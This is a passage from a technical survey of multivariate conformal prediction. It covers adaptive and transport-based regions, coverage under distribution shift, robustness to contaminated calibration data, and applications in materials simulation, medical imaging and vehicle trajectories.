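In the two-group example, an error of length r gets the new score $1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where σ is the local standard deviation. The new score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both groups, so a common threshold of 0.9 gives the adaptive discs of radius 2.15σ.

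In practice the probability has to be estimated by drawing K outcomes from the model for the input x and computing the share with a score no larger than that of y. Calibration then guarantees marginal coverage for any K and any model, but conditional coverage depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the model has the right standard deviation for the easy group but assumes 2 for the hard group when the true value is 3. After calibration, coverage is 92% for the easy cases and 68% for the hard ones.

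A small K also creates ties, which can lead to overcoverage. As Dheur and colleagues raised K, conditional coverage tended to improve and the regions tended to shrink.

The adaptive density and adaptive ball methods from the earlier comparison are both of this type. Dheur and colleagues also tested them at a target coverage of 80% in a simulation with a known answer, where the outcomes lie around a half-circle that shrinks as the single input grows. They chose the worst slab using one half of the test data and measured its coverage on the other half, so the result can exceed the target. Cluster error is based on the squared gaps between coverage and target within clusters of inputs.

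| Method | Worst-slab coverage | Cluster error × 100 | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 80.3% | 0.11 | 8.5 |
| Density, one threshold | 71.0% | 0.61 | 7.0 |
| Density, adaptive | 79.8% | 0.06 | 6.8 |
| Balls, one radius | 71.3% | 0.67 | 9.2 |
| Balls, adaptive | 82.2% | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| Latent balls | 81.1% | 0.05 | 8.2 |

The conversion brought worst-slab coverage for both the density and the ball method close to the target, with no increase in median area.

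Results on the 13 real datasets were similar. Adaptive balls, latent balls and adaptive density regions had the best conditional coverage on most of them. Methods with a single density threshold or ball radius had the worst, and boxes were in between. The ranking was much the same with the other two forecasting models, although boxes became competitive with random forest forecasts. All 13 datasets are large, so these results don't show how well a conditional distribution estimated from a few hundred cases would work.

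The intermediate and poor results occur because neither type of region adapts fully to the input. A union of L balls with a fixed radius has a limited total volume, however widely the outcomes at an input are spread. Boxes adapt their widths to the input but don't adapt to changes in the dependence between outputs, so their joint coverage can vary across inputs even when every single-output quantile is correct.

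### Training one conditional transport map

The latent-ball model in that study is a transport map trained by maximizing the likelihood of the data. Kondratyev, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Optimal Transport Meets Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, instead train a neural network on the transport problem itself. The network learns from all customers' data, so the method doesn't need a separate set of neighbors for each input.

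The network computes a function φ(u, x) and has a structure that makes φ convex in u. Its gradient with respect to u is the estimated quantile map at x. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(U,X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_u\big\{u^\top Y-\varphi(u,X)\big\}\Big],$$

where U is a draw from the reference distribution, independent of X. The vector u that attains the maximum for an outcome y is the estimated rank vector of y, and its length serves as the nonconformity score.

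Finding the maximum separately for every training case is slow, so Kondratyev and colleagues train a second network to predict the solution. In their simulations, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 15 seconds to 9. They also tried the entropy penalty, which replaces the maximum with an average over reference points. It took 11 seconds per pass and distorted the map more. On three simulated distributions with known maps, the version with the entropy penalty left 0.3% to 3.9% of the variance in the rank vectors unexplained, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for the version with a second network.

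Calibration again guarantees marginal coverage however badly the network fits. Kondratyev and colleagues also prove that the exact map gives regions with the smallest possible volume for their conditional coverage if the outputs at an input and the reference distribution belong to the same elliptical family, for example if both are normal. More generally, the proof requires the map to stretch volume equally at all points of the same rank. Skewed or curved distributions, for which flexible shapes are most attractive, can violate this condition.

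Kondratyev and colleagues compared the method with OT-CP, OT-CP+ and local ellipsoids on four real datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. On three of them, it had the smallest regions and competitive worst-slab coverage. If the network fits poorly, the rank vectors may be unevenly spread across directions, and a ball is then the wrong shape to calibrate. Applying OT-CP to the rank vectors corrects for this. The correction slightly improved conditional coverage, but the regions grew so much that the researchers call it a "questionable trade-off".

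### Changing the shape during calibration

All the methods so far fix the score before calibration and then choose one threshold. Bao and colleagues use the calibration data to choose the shape as well. Their minimax objective penalizes coverage gaps, and with K separate groups its inner maximum has the explicit form

$$\frac14\sum_{g=1}^K \frac{n_g}{n}\,(m_g-\alpha)^2,$$

where group g has $n_g$ of the n calibration cases and a miss rate of $m_g$. The single disc in the two-group example scores about 0.0096 on this measure, and the adaptive discs score zero.

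When a model predicts several outputs, the region can be an ellipsoid whose covariance matrix comes from a neural network, so that it can stretch and tilt as the input changes. Training this network requires gradients, but a yes-or-no indicator of whether an outcome falls inside the region doesn't provide useful ones, so Bao and colleagues replace it with a smooth S-shaped function.

The method loses the exact marginal guarantee because it uses the same cases to choose the shape of the regions and to count the misses, and does not treat the future case symmetrically with them. The theory instead bounds the mean squared coverage gap. With K groups, this gap exceeds the smallest one achievable within the chosen class of regions by at most a term of order (D + K)/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where D measures the complexity of the class. Recalibrating the size of the fitted regions on fresh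 data would restore the marginal guarantee. The objective also does not penalize volume, so a very long, thin ellipse that covers 90% of each group scores as well as a disc with the same coverage.

In simulations, the regions nevertheless turned out small. The outputs were normally distributed, with spreads that varied with a single input. These are the results for six outputs and a 90% target:

| Method | Root-mean-square coverage gap | Lowest local coverage |
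|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 3.7 points | 85.3% |
| Reweighting (Gibbs and colleagues) | 4.5 points | 84.4% |
| Localized, random center | 5.4 points | 82.8% |
| Split conformal, one threshold | 7.3 points | 78.7% |

The lowest local coverage comes from a search over short intervals of the input, the shortest of which hold about 400 of the 10,000 test cases. Even perfect regions would therefore score somewhat below 90%. The minimax method improves coverage only modestly over reweighting, but its regions are much smaller. Their median volume was about 150 times smaller than that of split conformal prediction, a 57% reduction in average width per output. With two outputs, the reduction in width was 38%.

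This comparison favors the minimax method because the other three had to use one covariance matrix for all inputs. In a fairer test, which predicted household spending on housing and health, all methods started from ellipsoids whose covariance matrix varied with the input. The minimax regions still had coverage closer to the target in most low-income or low-spending groups, and their coverage varied less across incomes.

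Bao and colleagues also tested whether calibration can even out coverage over an attribute that the prediction is not allowed to use. They predicted a single output, the violent crime rate of US communities, and withheld racial composition from the inputs but used it during calibration. Coverage was more balanced across racial groups than with the other methods.

How far the regions can adapt depends on how well the permitted inputs predict the hidden attribute. If those inputs could not distinguish the hard tenth of the lender's customers from the rest, every customer would have to get the same disc. Covering 90% of the hard cases would then take a radius of 6.4 for all customers, which would raise marginal coverage to 99%.

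## What happens to coverage when deployment data differ

So far, new cases have come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. In deployment, the share of hard inputs can change, and so can their outcomes. The table shows coverage at a 90% target in the two-group example (standard deviation 1 for easy inputs, 3 for hard ones), for all cases and for hard cases alone.

| Regions | 10% hard, as calibrated | 50% hard | 10% hard, with standard deviation 6 |
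|---|---|---|---|
| One disc for everyone, radius 2.59 | 90% / 31% | 64% / 31% | 88% / 9% |
| Local discs that assume 2 for the hard cases | 90% / 68% | 80% / 68% | 86% / 25% |
| Correct local discs | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 85% / 44% |

The middle column shows a covariate shift. Correct local discs have 90% coverage at every input, so changing the mix of inputs doesn't affect them. The single disc's coverage falls by 26 percentage points because the easy cases no longer offset the hard ones.

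The last column shows a concept shift in which the standard deviation for hard inputs doubles. The discs for these inputs, with a radius of 6.44, were correct before the shift but are now too small. Overall coverage drops by only five points. Unlabeled data cannot reveal the problem, but 20 hard cases with known outcomes would, because they would typically include about 11 misses instead of 2.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

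For covariate shift there is an exact correction. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by the density ratio w(x), which is the density of input x in deployment divided by its density in calibration. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the probability

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j)+w(x)},$$

and the remaining probability, $w(x)/\big(\sum_j w(X_j)+w(x)\big)$, goes to a score of infinity. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution of scores. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

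To see why this works, suppose we know the n + 1 cases but not which one is new. If the data are exchangeable, each case is equally likely to be the new one, but under covariate shift the probability is proportional to w at the case's input. The new score is therefore a draw from the weighted distribution of the n + 1 scores, so it is at most that distribution's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

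If half of the new cases are hard, each easy calibration case gets a weight of 5/9 and each hard one a weight of 5, so a hard case counts nine times as much as an easy one. With many calibration cases, the radius of the single disc rises from 2.59 to 5.38. Reweighting restores marginal coverage to 90% in the new population, but it does not even out coverage across inputs. The disc covers practically all the easy cases and only 80% of the hard ones.

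The proof holds for any score, including a transport rank whose map is fitted on a separate part of the data. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, a single output predicted from five inputs. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals had 90.8% coverage under the shift.

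The guarantee requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input seen in deployment can also occur in calibration. If the lender has no past customers under 25, it cannot use weighting to learn how large the prediction errors are for that group. Even with overlap, the region can be the whole output space. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that this happens exactly when the calibration cases together hold less than 1 − α of the probability. In the two-group example, hard inputs get infinite regions if there are fewer than about 45 calibration cases, compared with fewer than 9 without a shift.

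The deployment distribution must also be fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this case from feedback shift, in which the new inputs depend on the data already collected. A lender that uses its model to decide whom to advertise to faces feedback shift and needs different weights.

### What the density ratio costs

Unequal weights make the threshold less stable. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

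$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2},$$

which equals 360 for 1,000 calibration cases in the two-group example. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives a more precise answer. After a single calibration, the variance of coverage in deployment is approximately

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{S\le q\}-(1-\alpha)\big)^2\Big],$$

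where the expectation is over deployment cases and q is the threshold with exactly the right coverage. For the two groups, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 cases without a shift. The weighted cases are therefore worth only about 210 ordinary ones. The rule of thumb is too optimistic here because nearly all the misses are hard cases, which have the largest weights.

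Pournaderi also proves that the error shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ exactly when the chi-square divergence is finite. This divergence is the variance of the weight w over the calibration inputs. The largest possible weight does not affect this condition. For example, if a normally distributed input becomes more spread out, w has no upper limit, but the divergence is finite as long as the standard deviation rises by less than 41%. With larger increases, the error can shrink much more slowly.

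Small shifts in many inputs can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. If m independent normal inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size is roughly $n\,e^{-m/4}$. With n = 1,000 cases, that is about 780 for one input, 82 for ten and 7 for twenty.

In practice the ratio is also unknown, but it can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabeled deployment inputs. The estimate is $\hat w(x)=\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated probability that x comes from deployment. An unknown constant factor in w cancels when the weights are normalized. In the airfoil experiment, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage because the simulated shift had exactly the form it assumes, and there were only five input variables.

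Estimated weights can make coverage less variable than the true weights do. Suppose the lender knows that half of the new customers are hard. If it computes the weights from the group shares observed in the calibration data, instead of the true 90% and 10%, the standard deviation of coverage falls from 2.07 to 2.00 points. Pournaderi proves that such gains can occur when a parametric model of the ratio is correct and the calibration inputs help to fit it.

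A wrong ratio causes an error that more calibration data cannot remove. If the lender believes that 30% of the new cases are hard when the true share is 50%, the radius is 4.45 and coverage is 83%.

The weighted guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulates one output whose standard deviation equals its input, with 200 calibration cases and test inputs tilted toward the noisy end. The permitted miss rate was 10%, and two methods that ignore the shift exceeded it in 92% and 85% of 10,000 trials. A weighted conformal rule had an average miss rate of 9.5% but exceeded 10% in 43% of trials. The paper's own method exceeded 10% in 5% of trials, with intervals 22% longer than those of the weighted rule.

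### Correcting a shift without estimating the whole ratio

With images or hundreds of inputs, estimating w is often the hardest step. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid it by fitting a threshold h(x) that varies with the input. They choose h from a class of functions, together with a number β, to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_1\big[\ell(h(X),S)\big]+\lambda\Big(\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_1[h(X)^2]-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_2[h(X)]\Big).$$

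Here $\mathbb{E}_1$ averages over calibration cases, $\mathbb{E}_2$ averages over deployment inputs, and ℓ is the check loss at level 1 − α. Since $\mathbb{E}_2[h]=\mathbb{E}_1[wh]$, the penalty equals $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_1[(\beta h-w)^2]$ minus a constant. The penalty pulls βh toward the density ratio w, but the only deployment quantity needed to compute it is the average of h over unlabeled inputs.

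At the minimum, small changes to h and β have no first-order effect on the objective. If the class is linear and contains w, changing h in the direction of w gives

$$\mathbb{P}_2\big(S\le h(X)\big)=1-\alpha+2\lambda\beta\,\mathbb{E}_1\big[(w-\beta h)^2\big],$$

so with unlimited data, coverage in deployment is at least 1 − α when β is positive. If the class does not contain w, coverage can fall short by at most the root-mean-square distance from w to its closest approximation in the class. In finite samples there are further error terms, which vanish as the data grow.

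In one test, Joshi and colleagues used a dataset of crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with 127 inputs. They calibrated on communities where a given racial group's share of the population was at or below the median and tested on the rest. Over four such shifts, ordinary conformal prediction had too little coverage in two and too much in two. The new method's coverage was closer to the target.

The other test classified cell images from 14 laboratory experiments, each of which served once as the deployment data. The table shows how far coverage was from 90% on average.

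| Method | Average deviation from 90% |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio regularization | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust (estimates the ratio and the score quantiles) | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal | 4.03 points |
| Robust to a worst-case shift | 5.25 points |
| Split conformal | 5.36 points |

Weighting with an estimated ratio removed only a quarter of the error of split conformal prediction, much less than in the airfoil test. The new method removed 71% of the error, with regions of similar size.

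Like the airfoil test, these experiments predict a single number or a class label. The theory of Joshi and colleagues assumes scores between 0 and 1, so it can apply to transport ranks, but the shape of the regions stays fixed. If a single transport map is fitted when 90% of the cases are easy, its shape mostly reflects the easy errors and may be a poor fit for a population in which half the cases are hard. Localized methods are less prone to this problem. Min and colleagues combine them with density-ratio weights and prove that conditional coverage then approaches the target under covariate shift, again for a single output.

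None of these methods corrects a concept shift, which is a change in how the response depends on the inputs. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) notes that even using the true input ratio does not correct for this change.

### Bounding the loss when the shift is unknown

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that any shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the scores. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Split conformal prediction covers a new case when its score is at most a threshold q, so coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment scores, provided the new case is independent of the calibration data. When the share of hard cases rises from 10% to 50%, this distance is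 0.27 for the error lengths, and the single disc's coverage falls by 0.26. The bound is nearly exact here, but it can be computed only because the example's distributions are known.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound for data with any dependence. They give calibration case i a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. Write R for the list of all n + 1 scores and $R^i$ for the same list after exchanging the new case with case i. Then

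$$(1-\alpha)-\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in\hat C(X)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R,R^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

For exchangeable data the right-hand side is zero, so the weights do not reduce coverage. For independent data, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the scores of case i and the new case.

The bound justifies giving recent cases more weight when the data drift. Suppose the scores are independent and their distribution moves by 0.0001 in total variation with each case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 10 percentage points. If the weight falls by 1% with each step back in time, the limit is 2 points, but the effective sample size is only about 200. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted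 intervals stayed close to 90%.

These weights differ from density ratios. The user must fix them before seeing the data, and they do not fully correct any particular shift, but they need no model of the shift and also help against gradual concept drift. Computing the bound requires knowing the distances, so the bound explains when coverage will survive a shift but does not certify coverage in a given case.

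The total variation distance does not depend on where two score distributions differ, although a difference far from the threshold does not affect coverage. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* therefore uses the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Actual coverage differs from target coverage by at most $\sqrt{2LW}$, where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. By the triangle inequality, W is at most the sum of a covariate-shift part and a concept-shift part. Reweighting removes the covariate-shift part, and the method reduces the concept-shift part by training the model to have similar errors across several data sources.

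This bound can be useless as a guarantee. In the two-group example, it allows a coverage loss of more than 100 percentage points. It works better as a training objective. On six single-output datasets, the method reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%, with regions 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case approach. However, the deployment data were mixtures of sources the model had already seen with labels, so a new kind of concept shift could still cause large errors.

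### Enlarging regions for an assumed amount of shift

A lender that knows nothing about the form of a shift can still assume a limit on its size. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct regions with approximately the right coverage for every deployment distribution within a given f-divergence of the calibration distribution. The f-divergences include total variation and the chi-square divergence. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that the limit applies to the distributions of the scores.

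In practice the method calibrates at a higher level. If the chi-square divergence is at most ρ, then coverage β in calibration and coverage z in deployment satisfy

$$(\beta-z)^2\le\rho\,\beta(1-\beta).$$

The change from 10% to 50% hard cases has a chi-square divergence of 1.78. To guarantee z = 0.9 against every shift of that size, the lender must calibrate at β = 99.5%. The disc then has a radius of 7.3, and its coverage after this particular shift is 97.5%. Its area is 85% larger than that of the correctly reweighted disc because the lender doesn't know which shift will occur.

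The result depends heavily on the choice of divergence. If the standard deviation of the hard cases doubles, the chi-square divergence is infinite, so no finite ρ protects against the shift. The total variation distance, however, is only 0.047. A lender that guards against shifts up to that distance raises the order of the correct local discs from 0.90 to 0.947 and keeps 90% coverage overall, but coverage of the hard cases rises only from 44% to 52%.

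Cauchois and colleagues also estimate how much shift to expect. This estimate depends on evidence about past shifts, and future shifts may be larger. In the cell-image experiment above, the robust method missed the target coverage by almost as much as split conformal prediction did.

### Adjusting the level from feedback

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the lender can respond to its own misses without modeling the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea as adaptive conformal inference in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their original version adjusts the nominal coverage level. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyze a version that adjusts the threshold itself:

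$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha).$$

The region at time t contains every outcome with a score of at most $q_t$. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the observed outcome falls outside that region and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the method as gradient descent on the check loss, with one step per case.

The same algorithm works for vector outputs because a transport rank is a single number between 0 and 1. The threshold $q_t$ is the order of the region, and raising it enlarges the region at every input because the regions are nested. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the order by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel when one case in ten is a miss.

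For scores between 0 and 1 and a starting threshold in the same range, the long-run miss rate satisfies

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha\Big|\;\le\;\frac{1+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

for every sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. When $q_t$ exceeds 1, the region is the whole output space and cannot miss, so the threshold falls. When $q_t$ is below 0, the region is empty, so it misses and the threshold rises. The threshold therefore never moves more than 1 + η from where it started. Its total movement is η times the sum of $e_t-\alpha$, and dividing by ηT gives the bound. With η = 0.05, the average miss rate over 1,000 cases is within 2.1 percentage points of the target.

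This proof uses only the empty region and the whole output space. It doesn't require a good model, accurate ranks, nested regions or the stationary series that vector quantile autoregression assumes. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, since alternating between the empty region and the whole output space in the right proportion would also satisfy it. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls coverage averaged over the stream a weaker guarantee.

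The bound also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage at any one time. If the data are exchangeable and the ranks are uniform, a fixed order of 0.9 would give exactly 90% coverage. The update still moves the order after every case, so coverage at a given time has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.045\,\eta}$, or 4.7 percentage points for a step size of η = 0.05 and 2.1 points for η = 0.01. However, reducing η from 0.05 to 0.01 loosens the bound on the average after 1,000 cases from 2.1 points to 10.1.

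Gui and colleagues prove that some conflict between controlling the long-run miss rate and keeping coverage accurate at each time is unavoidable. Even when a region has exactly 90% coverage, its number of misses over 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of 30. The update with η = 0.05 never lets the count differ from its target by more than 21, so it has to make regions too large after unusually many misses and too small after unusually few. If the permitted deviation of the long-run miss rate shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/2}$, where $T$ is the number of cases, an algorithm can stay within it on every sequence and still be as accurate at each time, up to a constant factor, as split conformal prediction on independent data. Their algorithm does this by using the split conformal region and overriding it only when the limit would otherwise be broken. Any stricter limit makes coverage at individual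 times less accurate.

Coverage is also averaged over all inputs, so the average can be correct while coverage of the hard cases is low. After the standard deviation of the hard cases doubles, feedback raises the order of the local discs to about 0.94. Overall coverage returns to 90%, but coverage of the hard cases is 51%. Updating each group separately would fix this if the groups are known and hard cases arrive often enough.

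If a lender updates its 50% and 90% regions separately, the 50% region can temporarily become larger than the 90% one. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) updates all levels together, which keeps the regions nested at every step and gives long-run coverage at each level.

### Contaminated calibration data

Sometimes the errors are in the calibration data rather than the deployment data, for example because someone entered spending in the wrong currency. If a method fits the transport map on one part of the data and the radius on another, the effect depends on which part contains the errors.

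A small share of errors in the data that set the radius has a limited effect on coverage. Suppose the target is 90% and 5% of a large calibration sample is corrupt. If all the corrupt cases have very high ranks, coverage of clean cases rises to 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%. If they all have very low ranks, it falls to 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%. But at 10% corruption with very high ranks, the region can grow without limit.

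Errors in the data used to fit the map distort the region's shape. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of contaminated data that can move it arbitrarily far. González-Sanz and Avella Medina (2026), in *Breakdown properties of optimal transport maps*, show that for the transport quantile at a point u of the ball, the breakdown point equals the Tukey depth of u in the reference distribution. Earlier work had proved this for squared distance, and the new result extends it to a broad class of strictly convex transport costs, so choosing a different cost from this class would not raise the breakdown point.

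For the spherical uniform distribution, the depth of a point at distance τ from the center gives these breakdown points:

| Contour | One output | Two outputs | Three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Order 0.5 | 25% | 12% | 7.7% |
| Order 0.9 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.26% |

The median is as robust to gross errors as an estimate can be, but the outer contours are sensitive to them. With two outputs, about ten gross errors in the same direction among 1,000 cases can move part of the 90% contour arbitrarily far. Calibrating the radius on clean data would still guarantee marginal coverage, though the region could be very large.

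The influence function measures how far a quantile moves per unit of contamination as the amount of contamination tends to zero. It is bounded for a single output, but González-Sanz, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Influence Function of Transport-based Quantiles* that it is unbounded for two or more outputs, and that the most damaging contamination lies close to the quantile. Near the quantile, the effect grows like $1/r^{\,d-1}$, where d is the number of outputs and r is the distance between the contaminating point and the quantile after mapping both to the reference ball.

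They work out an example in which both the outcomes and the reference distribution are uniform on a ball. With two outputs, a small share t of contamination at distance r from the center moves the median by approximately

$$\frac t2\Big(\frac1r+r\Big).$$

For t = 0.1%, this is 0.001 at the edge of the disc and 0.005 at a distance of 0.1. Many copies of an ordinary-looking value can therefore move the median more than the same number of extreme values.

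This is consistent with the median's high breakdown point, because the formula describes the limit as t goes to zero, and a fixed amount of contamination near the center cannot push the median out of the disc. In the same example, contamination exactly at the center maps all reference points within a distance $t^{1/d}$ of the center to a single outcome. For t = 0.1%, that distance is 0.03 with two outputs and 0.5 with ten.

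The unbounded influence function also affects estimates from clean data. González-Sanz and colleagues show that it has infinite variance, which is evidence against the usual normal approximation for the error in estimated quantiles. They conjecture that with $d \ge 3$ outputs, the errors are heavy-tailed and shrink like $n^{-1/d}$. In simulations with three outputs and 16,000 observations, the distribution of the estimated medians was clearly not normal and matched the conjecture. Confidence bands that rely on normal theory are therefore suspect for these contours. The theorems assume densities between two positive constants on bounded convex sets, which excludes normally distributed outcomes and the spherical uniform reference, whose density is infinite at the center.

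## Joint regions for AI outputs and safety-relevant quantities

In practice, computing a joint region is often one step in a longer calculation or decision, and the region's coverage guarantee must still hold after the later steps. Applications in materials science and medical imaging show how the guarantee can hold or fail.

### Energies and forces in silicon crystals

Materials scientists often replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations with machine-learned models that use the positions of the atoms to predict the energy of the whole system, the force on each atom and the stress. In *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, Katharine Fisher and colleagues calibrated these predictions for silicon. Their model, a Gaussian process, also predicts a covariance matrix for all its errors, so the regions are ellipsoids. The score is the Mahalanobis distance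 divided by the square root of the number of outputs, which lets crystals of different sizes share one threshold.

The first test treated a crystal's energy and all its force components as one output vector, with 49 numbers for 16 atoms and 385 for 128 atoms. With 120 crystals for calibration and 80 for testing, the ellipsoids reached their target joint coverage. Separate intervals had the right coverage for each component, but at lower coverage targets, no test crystal had all its components covered.

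Joint coverage of 385 numbers is demanding because one bad component makes the whole vector a miss. The ellipsoids therefore covered nearly every individual component nearly all the time. Fisher and colleagues also tried conformal risk control, which calibrates the average of a chosen loss instead of the miss rate. One of their losses was the 90th percentile of a crystal's standardized component errors. The resulting regions were generally smaller and still covered most components, but they seldom covered the whole vector.

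Engineers usually want quantities computed from these predictions, such as the elastic constants, which describe how a crystal resists deformation. One route computes them as a linear function L of the energies of 24 slightly deformed crystals. If the region contains Y, then its image under L contains LY, so

$$\mathbb{P}\big(LY \in L\,\hat C(X)\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}\big(Y\in \hat C(X)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

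The image of an ellipsoid under a linear map is another ellipsoid with a simple formula, but it has excess coverage when the map reduces the dimension. For 24 independent standard normal errors, the 90% ball has a radius of 5.8. Its projection onto three dimensions has the same radius, although a radius of 2.5 would be enough for 90% coverage there.

Ellipsoids can still be much smaller than boxes, because elastic constants depend on differences between energies. An error that all the deformed crystals share cancels in a difference, and the covariance matrix accounts for this. When the target vector included two constants that are equal by symmetry, boxes built from separate intervals had up to roughly a thousand times the volume of the ellipsoids. The forecasts were often poor, with median relative errors of 32%, 222% and 32% for the three constants on the energy route.

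The elastic-constant experiment also broke two assumptions. Each test case contained 24 deformations of one crystal, but the calibration cases were 200 random groups of 24 drawn from only 100 crystals. Each crystal therefore appeared about 48 times, and errors were less correlated within a calibration group than within a test case. In simulations, this kind of mismatch made coverage too high. The workflow also uses finite differences and lets the learned model adjust the atoms' positions, which calibration on single crystals does not capture. The resulting approximation errors lowered coverage, and it fell below the target with a smaller step size or a larger crystal. The ellipsoids met their target in the main tests, but partly because the two effects offset each other, so the result is weak evidence that the guarantee applied.

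A final test concerned the energy needed to remove one atom, which is the difference between two predicted energies. Bonferroni intervals were up to 2.3 times as wide as intervals from a score built for that difference. A user who knows in advance which derived quantity matters should calibrate that quantity.

### Landmarks in medical images

Orthodontists and veterinarians take measurements from X-rays by marking anatomical points, called landmarks. In *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction*, Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) calibrated regions for automatically placed landmarks. They used 400 X-rays of human skulls with 19 landmarks each, 472 X-rays of dog pelvises with 12 each, and 399 three-dimensional CT scans of skulls with 14 each.

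Their own method divides the image into cells and trains a network to give each cell a probability. It interpolates between cells to get a density and uses that density as the score, so a region can have any shape. The table compares it with other methods at a coverage target of 95%. The first row shows a common uncalibrated method, which fits a normal distribution to the network's output.

| Method | Skull X-rays: coverage | Median / mean area (mm²) | CT scans: coverage | Median / mean volume (mm³) |
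|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted normal, uncalibrated | 78.6% | 4.3 / 5.9 | 81.9% | 22 / 627 |
| Bonferroni boxes | 95.5% | 14.6 / 55.3 | 97.4% | 542 / 36 million |
| Ellipsoids | 94.6% | 9.8 / 15.8 | 95.0% | 73 / 2,972 |
| Cell density | 94.6% | 9.0 / 12.1 | 93.2% | 51 / 66 |

The mean box for the CT scans has a volume of 36 liters, several times that of a human head, because a few cases with very large predicted errors dominate the average. The cell-density regions avoid this problem. Their coverage of 93.2% is below the target, but with about 100 scans each for calibration and testing, this shortfall could be chance. Other uncalibrated methods did far worse than the fitted normal. For example, regions from an ensemble of networks covered only 25% of the landmarks on the skull X-rays.

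Each region here jointly covers only the two or three coordinates of one landmark. A diagnosis can depend on several landmarks. If misses were independent, all 19 regions on a skull X-ray would contain their landmarks only 38% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 19 landmarks would need at least 379 calibration images, and the study had 100. A single score for all 38 coordinates would need only 19 images.

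### Vehicle paths and language models

Research on vehicle trajectories uses several kinds of regions. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses 2,000 calibration cases at an intersection to build ellipses and multi-part regions for a vehicle's position at one future time, up to three seconds ahead. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each time horizon, which lets the regions grow with time but does not guarantee that the whole path stays inside them. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes an approach that uses a copula, a model of how errors at different times depend on each other.

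The experiments in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predict a whole path of 24 numbers jointly, using a union of regions that each represent one way the path could go. The union and a single box both had about 90% coverage, but on one driving dataset the union's volume was about 16 orders of magnitude smaller, which makes it 4.8 times narrower per number on average. Vehicles that may turn left or right produce separate clusters of outcomes, and transport regions fill the gap between clusters, so unions are a natural choice here.

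For language models, the method most similar to the center-outward approach is in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses conditional optimal transport to estimate quantiles of the probability that a partial solution will succeed. In its example, quantiles from ordinary quantile regression crossed, while the transport quantiles stayed in order. But this probability is a single number. No published study appears to use conditional center-outward regions for vehicle paths or for a language model scored on several safety measures.

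### A hypothetical forecast of three safety rates

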